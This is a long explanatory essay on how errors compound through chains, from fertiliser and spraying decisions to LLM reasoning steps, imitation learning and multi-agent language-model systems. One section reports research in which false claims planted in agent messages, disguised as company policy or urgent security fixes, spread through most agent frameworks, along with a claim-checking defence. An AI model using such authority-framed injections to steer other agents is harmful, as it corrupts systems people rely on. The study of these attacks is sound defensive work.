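Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If a field has n places with independent noise, then:

typical error of the field average = √(bias² + noise² ÷ n)

With no bias and 28 kilograms of noise in each of 100 places, the typical error of the average is only 2.8 kilograms. But a grower usually has one yield forecast for the whole field, so its 20-kilogram error is the same everywhere. That error acts as a bias for the season, even if the forecast is too high one year and too low the next, and it raises the typical error of the average to about 20 kilograms.

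Soil errors may also cancel less than the number of places suggests. If software estimates the 100 places from 16 soil samples, there are only about 16 independent errors, so averaging reduces a noise of 20 kilograms to 5 kilograms rather than 2.

Averaging corrects the field's total fertiliser use but not the amount each place gets. If one place gets 28 kilograms too much and another gets 28 too little, the average is right, but the grower loses money in both.

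### What a wrong rate costs

Just past the most profitable rate, an extra kilogram of nitrogen loses almost nothing, because the grain it adds is worth nearly as much as it costs. Each further kilogram loses a little more than the one before. If this loss per kilogram rises steadily, the total loss grows with the square of the error, just as the area of a triangle quadruples when its base and height both double:

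loss ≈ c × (error in the rate)²

The constant c is half the curvature of the profit curve at its peak. Applying too little reduces profit in the same way, because each missing kilogram would have earned slightly more than it cost.

This formula predicts that an error of 30 kilograms reduces yield by (30 ÷ 20)², or 2.25, times as much as an error of 20. The median losses that Wang and Yang found, 0.052 and 0.023 tonnes per hectare, have a ratio of 2.26. Both losses give a c of about 0.000058. The close match is weak evidence for the formula, since any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak, and Wang and Yang fitted each curve through only three yields. The data are more useful for estimating c.

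The formula becomes less accurate further from the peak. For an error of 50 kilograms, it gives a loss of 0.14 tonnes, while the curve in Wang and Yang's illustration gives 0.11. They also report that the worst tenth of losses from the standard British advice reached 1.7 to 3.5 tonnes per hectare, depending on prices. By the formula, even a loss of 1.7 tonnes would require an error of about 170 kilograms, so the formula is a poor guide to rare, severe losses.

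For moderate errors, bias and noise contribute separately to the expected loss:

expected loss ≈ c × (bias² + noise²)

In the example, a noise of 33 kilograms causes a loss of about 0.06 tonnes per hectare, or £12 with wheat at £200 a tonne. A bias of 30 kilograms raises the loss to 0.11 tonnes, or £23. Removing the bias would save about £10 per hectare, while replacing the machine with a perfect one would save only £3.

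Economists call this a flat payoff function. In *Flat Earth Economics* (2006), the agricultural economist David Pannell argues that large deviations from the best decision often make little difference, so adjusting inputs through precision farming often brings little benefit. His argument covers decisions about how much of an input to use, which can be slightly wrong, but not every decision about whether to act at all.

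### Decisions with a threshold

Suppose a sprayer treats any place where it estimates at least 6 weeds per square metre, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Where the real density is 8, the estimate falls below 6 only 2% of the time. Where the real density is 6.5, it does so 31% of the time. The chance of a wrong action depends on this ratio:

distance from the threshold ÷ standard deviation of the error

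Bias shifts every estimate towards or away from the threshold. If the detector also counts one weed too few on average, the sprayer misses 16% of places with 8 weeds and 69% of places with 6.5.

A threshold can therefore remove an error completely or make it much larger. At a density of 12, counting two weeds too few doesn't change the dose, but at 6.1, an estimate 0.2 too low changes it from full to zero. The machine's log doesn't show how close the decision was.

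The cost of a wrong decision near the threshold depends on what the threshold represents. If it is the density at which spraying just pays for itself, spraying and not spraying are about equally good there, so even frequent mistakes cost little. But many thresholds are not break-even points. For example, an agent might pay any invoice it is at least 90% confident is genuine. If it gives a fraudulent invoice 91% when it should have given it 89%, the company loses the full amount.

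### When every step must be right

A popular argument about AI holds that long chains of steps are bound to fail. If each step is right with probability p, then n steps are all right with probability:

reliability = pⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common argument that errors compound in language models, which write text in short pieces called tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of error, only 37% of 100-token answers would be entirely correct. With a 5% chance of error per step, 40% of results would be wrong after ten steps.

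*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this formula: every step has the same chance of failure, failures are independent, and the final answer is right only if every step is right. The last assumption excludes later corrections, mistakes that cancel, and steps that don't affect the result.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to argue, more optimistically, that a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. This gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

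Now suppose that each later step also repairs 30% of the errors it receives. The share of wrong results after each step is:

new share wrong = 0.05 × share right + 0.70 × share wrong

The error rate is 5% after the first step and 8% after the second. It levels off at about 14%, or 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), where repairs balance new errors. It nearly reaches this level after ten steps, and further steps barely change it.

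This result assumes that the later steps can detect every kind of error. A spreader's valve, for example, can't detect a wrong soil test. The last row of the following table assumes that each step has a 4% chance of making an error that later steps can repair and a 1% chance of making one that they never can:

| Assumption | Wrong after 10 steps | Wrong after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40% | 99% |
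| Each step repairs 30% of existing errors | 14% | 14% |
| The same, but one new error in five is permanent | 20% | 68% |

Repair helps over a chain of ten steps even if it misses some kinds of error, but over a hundred steps the errors it never fixes account for most of the failures.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the repair formula on eight language models and eight sets of questions. They asked each model to reconsider its answer five times, showing it only its latest answer. They measured how often the model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one in a single round. From these two rates, the formula closely predicted the accuracy of later rounds. When they changed the accuracy of the first answers, the final accuracy stayed the same.

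Extra checking can therefore do harm. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones at each check, accuracy moves towards 86% from any starting point, so a set of answers that was 95% right at first would get worse. However, Yang and colleagues studied repeated attempts at the same question, and the rates may not be as constant in a chain where each step does a different job.

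### When the risk per step changes

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that pⁿ fails for language models because errors are not independent and are more likely at some tokens than others. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. The other tokens are easier to predict and should become even easier as the text gets longer.

Unequal risk alone would not make a 100-token answer more likely to be entirely correct. If nine critical tokens carried all the risk and the average number of errors stayed at one, each would have an 11% chance of error, and only 35% of answers would be entirely correct. Longer answers would be more likely to be correct than pⁿ predicts if the number of critical tokens grew more slowly than the text. If a 1,000-token answer also had only nine, each with the same 11% risk, the share of entirely correct answers would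 still be 35%, whereas pⁿ gives less than 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues present their model as a synthesis of other people's results and note that nobody has yet measured all its parts on one benchmark.

The risk of an error can also rise along the chain. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15.

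To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Deleting the earlier history also helped the models that answered directly.

Lengthening a task can even make its early steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, 100 chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a long version with 48 steps and a short version with only the first 24. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long runs.

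Only 72% of the 48-step runs got even the first half right, while 87% of the 24-step runs succeeded. If the risk of error per step were constant, 76% of the 48-step runs would have succeeded in full. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more answers made little difference. This suggests that giving each step only the information it needs could reduce errors. However, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the error rate per step stayed stable as a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi grew.

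Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the risk of failure changes within a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In 2026, he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, but Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern of success rates.

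Suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk per step and the other half have a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After ten steps, most of the surviving runs are on the easy tasks, so the average risk among them is 3.5%, although no task has become safer. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to check the same steps in tasks of different lengths, as Zhao did.

### Learning from an expert who never gets lost

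In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. Its actions then determine what it encounters next. A beginner who learned to drive by watching perfect laps would know how to stay on the road, but wouldn't know how to get back after drifting off.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the cost of this can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert would encounter. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most about Tε. If the learner never finds its way back, that mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected loss is at most about:

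T × Tε = T²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, a learner that never recovers from an error makes about 5 mistakes on average. With 200 steps it makes about 19, nearly four times as many. A learner that recovered at once would average only 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the loss can't exceed the number of steps, so it grows with the square of the number of steps only while mistakes are fairly rare.

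In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a racing kart on a track floating in space. Training it on more recordings of the human expert did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. They then let the program drive while the expert supplied the correct steering for each situation it reached. They added these examples to the training data, retrained the program and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, the program never fell off.

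This method, called DAgger, reduces the bound to uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But after an irreversible mistake, u can be as large as T, and the method then doesn't guarantee any improvement. For example, an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't restore it by knowing what an expert would do next.

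Even without DAgger, loss that grows with the square of the number of steps is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of steps when a learner simply copies recordings of an expert. The result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and a learner that can represent that behaviour. The learner must also use one rule for all steps, and its training must penalise it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability.

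Errors can grow faster than the square of the number of steps when actions are on a continuous scale, such as steering angles or fertiliser rates. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, predictable imitator's errors can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances normally die away. The recordings it learns from may not show how the system responds to corrections, so a correction that would steady one system can unsettle another that looks the same in the data. In their simulation of such a system, taking no action eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem.

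Language models face similar risks. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst case, in which errors grow with the square of the number of steps, for a student model that learns only from a teacher's text. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger, the 2010 remedy, to small software-writing agents and reports consistent gains. The student and teacher take turns at random, and the teacher supplies the correct action. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler version in which the teacher takes over partway through the student's attempt and finishes it. This version lacks DAgger's guarantee because the teacher's actions also shape the situations after the switch.

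*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a program that searches for the documents needed to answer a question. The program finds one passage at a time and adds it to the next search, so a wrong passage affects every later search. On questions that needed four passages, 19% of searches included a wrong passage at the second step, 70% at the third and 89% at the fourth.

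A search counts as contaminated from its first wrong passage onwards, so every increase in these percentages comes from searches that were clean until then. The rapid growth therefore doesn't show that early mistakes caused later ones. About 63% of the clean searches went wrong at the second step, compared with 19% at the first, probably because the later passages were harder to find.

Qiu and colleagues provide better evidence. When they deleted the wrong passages from contaminated searches, the chance of finding a correct passage rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. They then trained the program on searches that contained its own mistakes, and it recovered far more often. Training it on correct searches with artificial mistakes added gave about half as much improvement, so it mattered that the training used the kinds of mistakes the program actually made.

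### From one season to the next

A farm's chain runs once a season, but its records can carry an error from one season to the next. Suppose a spreader's log shows 30 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare each year when only 27 reached the ground, and each harvest removes 30. Software that tracks nutrients from these records will show a balance while the soil loses 3 kilograms per hectare a year. After ten years, the hidden deficit is 30 kilograms per hectare. A soil test every five years would keep the hidden deficit from exceeding 15, because the test doesn't depend on the log.

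Software that uses last season's yield as the next season's expected yield creates a different loop. A patch that gets too little nitrogen yields less, so the software lowers its yield estimate and recommends less nitrogen for the next season. How long the error lasts depends on the loop's gain, which is the fraction of the error that carries over from one season to the next. Near the most profitable rate, an extra kilogram of nitrogen might add 5 kilograms of grain. A shortage of 20 kilograms then reduces yield by 0.1 tonnes, and the rule of 25 kilograms per tonne lowers the next rate by 2.5 kilograms. The gain is 0.125, so the error almost disappears within two seasons.

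On a starved patch, a kilogram of nitrogen might add 30 kilograms of grain. The gain is then 0.75, and the same shortage is still more than 6 kilograms after four seasons. If the machine also applies 10 kilograms too little every season, the shortage builds up towards a limit:

lasting error = new error each season ÷ (1 − gain)

The limit is 40 kilograms on the starved patch and about 11 near the most profitable rate. If a kilogram of nitrogen added more than 40 kilograms of grain, the gain would exceed 1 and the shortage would grow every season until the grower noticed or the crop's response changed.

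Weed populations can have the same threshold between growth and decline. If each surviving weed leaves ten descendants the next year, a sprayer that kills 95% of the weeds halves the population every year, while one that kills 85% lets it grow by half each year until the weeds run out of space. A modest difference in detection can therefore determine whether the weed population shrinks or grows.

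Retraining the software on the farm's records may not reveal a bias in its advice. If the farm always follows the advice, the records contain no results from other rates, just as the kart program's recordings contained almost no examples of recovery. Kindred and colleagues' test strips would supply those results.

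## How errors spread among language-model agents

Unlike a sprayer's valve, a language-model agent that receives a false sentence can correct it, repeat it, leave it out or reword it into a different mistake. An agent that would have answered correctly on its own is also prone to switching to a wrong answer after reading a wrong message, a failure that has no equivalent in farm machines.

### One wrong message

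Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafted an answer to a question, and a second agent, the receiver, gave the final answer. The receiver also had the evidence it needed, such as the passages containing the answer or a description of the database it had to query. The researchers ran each question with the draft shown and with it hidden. They used five sets of questions and tested five models as receivers. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the drafts in the main experiment.

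The receivers could answer 2,667 cases correctly without the drafts, but got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong with them. The worst result was from Kimi K2.6, which lost 24 of 75 correct answers (32%) when writing database queries. The researchers checked 82 lost answers in detail and found that in 77, the receiver had given the same wrong answer as the draft. If the drafts had only confused the receivers, the errors would have varied.

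Gong and colleagues then tested several possible explanations. Getting a second attempt explained few of the lost answers. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2 correct database answers when it had the same number of attempts without a draft, compared with 17 when it saw one. To test whether the receivers were deferring to a teammate, the researchers called the draft "unverified tool output", which made no clear difference. Letting the receiver answer before seeing the draft didn't help, and neither did telling it to prioritize the evidence.

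The researchers rewrote drafts to reverse their conclusions while keeping the format and the citations. In all 11 combinations of model and task that they tried, accuracy fell when they replaced a right conclusion with a wrong one and rose when they did the reverse. When they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations, so the reasoning around a conclusion probably adds to its influence.

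Asking receivers to reason step by step did not reliably solve the problem. Two annotators read 60 of the resulting explanations from the two stronger models. They agreed almost perfectly that the receiver had cited relevant evidence and then followed the draft anyway. Nobody yet knows why, and the explanations may not reveal the reason, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

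### When a message helps

The same drafts also rescued answers that the receivers would have got wrong. For receivers with evidence, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, with an average change in accuracy of −0.6 percentage points. The balance depended largely on how good the receiver was compared with the sender. These are the results for two receivers on the same 120 questions, which require combining facts from several passages:

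| Receiver | Correct without the draft | Lost after reading it | Wrong without the draft | Fixed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 1 | 53 | 29 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 9 | 20 | 2 |

GLM-5 already answered most questions correctly, so a draft had more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. On four of the five sets of questions, all three of the strongest receivers were less accurate on average when they read GPT-4o-mini's drafts. A company that has a strong model review a weaker model's work may therefore get better answers by having the strong model start from the evidence. Drafts from better senders did less damage. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4's drafts were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o-mini's, and they spoiled fewer correct answers, though still some.

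A draft with a wrong conclusion can still help the model that receives it. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for another set of questions, 87 had a wrong conclusion. These drafts lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions it could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the 69 it couldn't. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, the receiver found the correct answer somewhere in the draft's reasoning. A prescription map includes no reasoning, so a wrong number on it can't be corrected this way.

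This makes it risky to filter out suspicious messages. On the database questions, hiding a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but hiding a right one lowered it by 20.7. A filter does more good than harm only if the share of its warnings that are correct exceeds:

loss from hiding a right draft ÷ (loss from hiding a right draft + gain from hiding a wrong one)

For the database questions, this is 20.7 ÷ 31.6, or 66%. For the questions in the table, it is 94%, because hiding a wrong draft gained only 1.7 points and hiding a right one lost 25.4.

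Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the filter. Its warnings were correct 92% of the time on the database questions, and hiding the drafts it flagged raised accuracy from 40% to 46%. On the other set, where only 13% of drafts were wrong, its warnings were correct 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. Both sets are small, so the estimates of these changes are imprecise.

In all these experiments, the receivers had complete and correct evidence. An agent that has to search for its own evidence will often have less, and would then depend more on the draft.

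### Chains that rewrite a text

In longer chains, each agent may revise what the others have written. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three agents in turn write about ten topics, including photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original request and all the earlier versions. The researchers split every version into separate claims, compared these with reference facts and had a language model judge them as well. This gave each version a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content. They then defined an amplification factor:

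amplification factor = last agent's hallucination score ÷ first agent's hallucination score

The factor averaged 0.84 in chains of two agents (0.345 ÷ 0.413) and 0.64 in chains of three (0.272 ÷ 0.422). Since both are below 1, unsupported content decreased along the chain. The models made these errors themselves, without any planted by the researchers.

Corrections account for only part of the lower scores. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as preserved errors and 7% as made worse. Agents deleted another 11%. Deletion alone can produce a factor below 1. If a text makes ten claims and four are unsupported, deleting two of the four without correcting any lowers the unsupported share from 40% to 25%, a factor of about 0.63.

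Agents also removed or spoiled some true statements. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent that looked up documents before writing was more prone to unsupported claims than the chains, with a hallucination score of 0.352, but it was also more accurate, at 0.815.

The factor also mixes the effect of an agent's position with the effect of its model. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for third agents, so GPT-5.3 must have written first in the main runs and Llama third. Part of the improvement along the chain may therefore reflect Llama's more cautious writing.

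A separate test that varied the order supports this. The final score was 0.26 to 0.27 when Llama wrote last and 0.33 to 0.34 when GPT-5.3 did. But GPT-5.3 scored better when it wrote last than when it wrote first, where it averaged 0.42. Reading earlier versions probably helped, though by less than the factor of 0.64 suggests.

### The shape of the network

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much worse results when they planted an error. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. They tested six frameworks (software packages for running groups of agents), with three or four agents in each. Two frameworks arranged the agents in a chain. Two used a star, in which a central manager exchanges messages with each worker. The other two used a mesh, in which all agents read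 the same conversation.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow. The result may therefore reflect obedience to instructions more than how agents treat an ordinary mistake in another agent's message.

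In a star network, an error that began with the manager spread to every agent in both frameworks. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was much lower, at 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because a worker's error can reach the other workers only if the manager passes it on.

In a mesh, an agent may meet the same error several times. Xie and colleagues model each message from an agent with the error as a separate chance of adopting it:

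chance of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

β is the chance that one message passes the error on, and k is the number of agents already repeating it. In a mesh of five agents, they estimated β at 0.37. One agent then has a 37% chance of passing the error on, and three together have a 75% chance. The formula treats repetitions as independent, even when all three agents copied the same source. To estimate β, the researchers tracked a meaningless codeword, so it measures how readily agents copy text rather than how readily they accept a false claim.

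From this model, Xie and colleagues derive a warning rule. A small error should grow if:

β × ρ > δ

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network's loops multiply what passes through them. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a mesh and 2 in a star. It is 0 in a one-way chain, which has no loops, so the rule predicts that an error there will never spread widely. But in the same experiment, the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a one-way chain. The rule describes errors that keep circulating, whereas an error in a chain can reach the agent that acts by passing through each agent once. The rule is therefore a poor warning of errors in the kind of chain most like a farm's.

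Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. However, they measure only how many rounds of work already contained the error when a correction arrived, which was 1.0 for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. A later correction has more to undo, but the count does not measure whether it succeeds.

The number of agents that receive an error directly can matter as much as the links between them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of agent network that answered questions from Wikipedia passages. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

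An error in a shared input affects every agent that uses it, just as an error in a single yield forecast affects a grower's whole field. When five agents read the same document, voting can correct a misreading by one of them but not an error in the document itself. Even the largest model tested, with 122 billion parameters, lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong, though it was the most accurate without planted errors.

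With an older 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut a mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, while the accuracy of a network with a feedback loop fell only from 34% to 28%. A test on clean inputs would have favoured the mesh, even though it was far less accurate with the error.

### How the error is worded

Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages, without changing any agent's instructions. A bare false claim reached the final result in close to 0% of runs for almost every combination of framework and task, although the rate was 47% for MetaGPT on mathematics problems. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77 to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

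CrewAI and LangGraph both arrange agents in a star, but CrewAI's rates were 32 to 52%, while LangGraph's were 98 to 100%. A network's shape alone therefore cannot predict its resistance, and details such as how the manager selects and repeats messages probably matter too.

The effect of disguise is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that the sender's label made no clear difference, because the two studies tested different changes. Gong and colleagues changed only the description of where a draft answer came from, whereas Xie and colleagues turned a claim into an instruction backed by authority. Accidental errors rarely look like urgent security fixes, so the highest rates are more relevant to deliberate attacks. But an accidental error can still appear in a fluent, well-argued draft like those that misled Gong's receivers.

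To limit the spread, Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and records where each one came from and whether the system has confirmed it. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either checks claims of unknown accuracy or passes them on with a warning.

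| Defence | Runs with an uninfected result | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per usable, uninfected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim record, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim record, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, an existing message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

The 32% in the first row is for agents that reviewed their own work. In a related test with no defence, only 2% of runs ended with an uninfected result. The averages also include the bare claims, which self-review usually handled well. Against disguised claims alone, self-review protected about 6% of runs, while the fastest setting of the claim record protected about 86%. AGrail kept most final results free of the error, but mainly because few runs produced anything usable.

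Detecting false claims did little good unless the system could also block them. When the researchers switched off blocking, only 3% of runs ended with an uninfected result, although the system still used time and tokens on checks. The claim record's checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, an advantage many real systems would lack. For a new market analysis or research question, such a collection of facts may not exist.

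### Predicting where errors will spread

Testing every possible error in a large network would take a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues tried to predict an error's effect on the whole network from measurements of each agent. They ran the same task with and without an error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They then combined these responses along every path from the error to the final output.

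In a simplified version, suppose three agents work in a row and each passes on 60% of any change it receives, a gain of 0.6. A change of 1 at the start becomes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, at the end. If the third agent also reads the first agent's output directly, this second path adds 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which brings the total to 0.576, more than double the effect of the chain alone. The actual method uses tables of gains because it tracks four types of error at once, including factual errors and irrelevant content, and one type can turn into another.

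The method's predictions of how much the final output would change in each test condition had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes. A regression that predicted the final change directly from the initial error, ignoring the steps between, reached 0.47. The method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. It can help a developer decide which arrangement to examine first, but it gives only a rough idea of how far an output will move.

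A final answer can remain correct after extensive changes or become wrong after a one-word change, so Yu and colleagues also tested whether the measurements could guide repairs. They disabled one agent's normal function, which lowered accuracy to about 17%, and then used a version of their method to choose one agent whose instructions to restore. Accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the intact network's 32%. All of these tests used Qwen models.

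Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the chance that each agent's answer is wrong after a run has finished. An earlier method they compare theirs with assumes that a riskier sender can never make the receiver safer. Theirs allows for a receiver that notices and corrects the error, by learning two effects for each exchange:

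receiver's risk score = own score + (1 − r) × effect if the sender is right + r × effect if the sender is wrong

r is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong. The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. Suppose the receiver's own score is −1, which means a 27% risk, and the effects are −1 for a right sender and +2 for a wrong one. If r is 25%, the total is −1.25 and the receiver's risk falls to 22%. If r is 75%, the total is 0.25 and the risk rises to 56%. For an exchange in which the receiver visibly corrects the sender, the second effect could be negative.

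Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on groups of four agents answering mathematics, medical and general questions. They measured how often the method rated a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. Using the agents' exchange as well as the receiver's answer improved this score by about 0.05 on average. In chains, carrying risk forward from earlier agents instead of judging each sender alone raised the score from 0.631 to 0.655.

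These gains are modest, and the agents were small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The learned effects are associations, so they do not prove that a message caused an error. Because the method requires the receiver's answer, it can identify work to repeat but cannot prevent the mistake.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The studies differ in where their errors came from, which limits how far their results can be compared:

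| Study | Source of errors | Models or systems | What counted as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Sender's own mistakes | GPT-4o-mini as main sender, five receivers | Correct answers lost or wrong ones fixed |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B | Unsupported claims in each version |
| Xie and colleagues | Planted | Six agent frameworks | Agents or final results relying on the error |
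| Yu and colleagues | Planted | Three Qwen models, 9 to 122 billion parameters | Lost accuracy and changes in the output |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes | Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Ranking of wrong answers above right ones |

Planting an error lets researchers follow one known falsehood through a network, but the result depends strongly on the wording and starting point they choose. Natural errors give a better idea of everyday rates, but they tend to occur on hard questions, where the next agent is likely to struggle even without the first agent's mistake. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the receiving agent's mistakes only on questions it could answer alone. Their study is therefore the best evidence that an ordinary mistake by one agent causes a mistake by another.

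The models named in the table are also weaker than the best available in late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes to pass on, so the rates may now be lower. But Yu's largest model was still vulnerable to errors in shared input, and some of Gong's strongest receivers lost the most from reading weak drafts.

Groups of agents can fail in other ways besides passing on false statements. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agent runs and identified 14 types of failure in three categories: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result.

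## How uncertainty should pass from one component to the next

The receivers in Gong and colleagues' experiments got a draft answer with no estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. Most prescription maps also lack one. A component can pass on its uncertainty in several forms, but the more detailed forms help only if the next component can use them.

### One nitrate reading in five forms

Suppose the 16 nitrate readings from the Nebraska cornfield average 5 parts per million, but one square reads 9. The nitrogen formula could receive that reading in any of these forms:

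| Form | What the formula receives for the square |
|---|---|
| Bare value | 9 ppm |
| Value with a score | 9 ppm, typical error 2.4 |
| Interval with a guarantee | 5 to 13 ppm, correct for at least 90% of squares |
| Samples | 1,000 possible values, or 1,000 possible maps of the field |
| Raw evidence | The laboratory sheet, sampling date, core positions and notes |

When the formula receives only a value, with no estimate of its uncertainty, it gives the square 147 pounds of nitrogen per acre, compared with 179 for a square at the field average. This requires only arithmetic, but the formula has to treat an unreliable reading exactly like a reliable one.

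A typical error lets the receiver decide how much weight to give the reading. In Hoskinson and colleagues' Idaho field, the variance was 5.53 for a single reading's error and about 1.24 for real differences between points. If the cornfield is similar, the best estimate moves only part of the way from the field average to the reading:

share of the gap to keep = 1.24 ÷ (1.24 + 5.53) ≈ 0.18

The estimate is then about 5.7 parts per million, and the one extra number raises the rate from 147 pounds to 173. But someone has to take repeated samples to find that number, and the receiver also needs a figure for how much nitrate really varies across the field.

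A confidence score between 0 and 1 is harder to use, because the receiver also needs information about what the score refers to. A laboratory may be 95% sure that it measured a soil sample correctly, even though the sample poorly represents the square of field it came from. The score must also be calibrated, so that statements given 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

A method called conformal prediction can produce an interval with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the reliable value. The laboratory might take 99 past squares for which it has both a single reading and a much more reliable value, such as the average of many cores. It sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th, say 4 parts per million. For a new square from the same population, the reading plus or minus 4 then has at least a 90% chance of containing the reliable value, whatever the shape of the error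 distribution. The receiver must be able to act on a range, here 115 to 179 pounds of nitrogen.

The guarantee holds only on average across all squares. With the Idaho variances and normally distributed errors, an interval around a reading as high as 9 would contain the true value only about 77% of the time, because unusually high readings tend to be too high. The guarantee also fails if heavy rain makes this year's squares unlike the past ones. It weakens when a decision uses several intervals, since two 90% intervals are guaranteed to both contain their true values only at least 80% of the time. For ten intervals to have a joint guarantee of 90%, each would need a guarantee of 99%.

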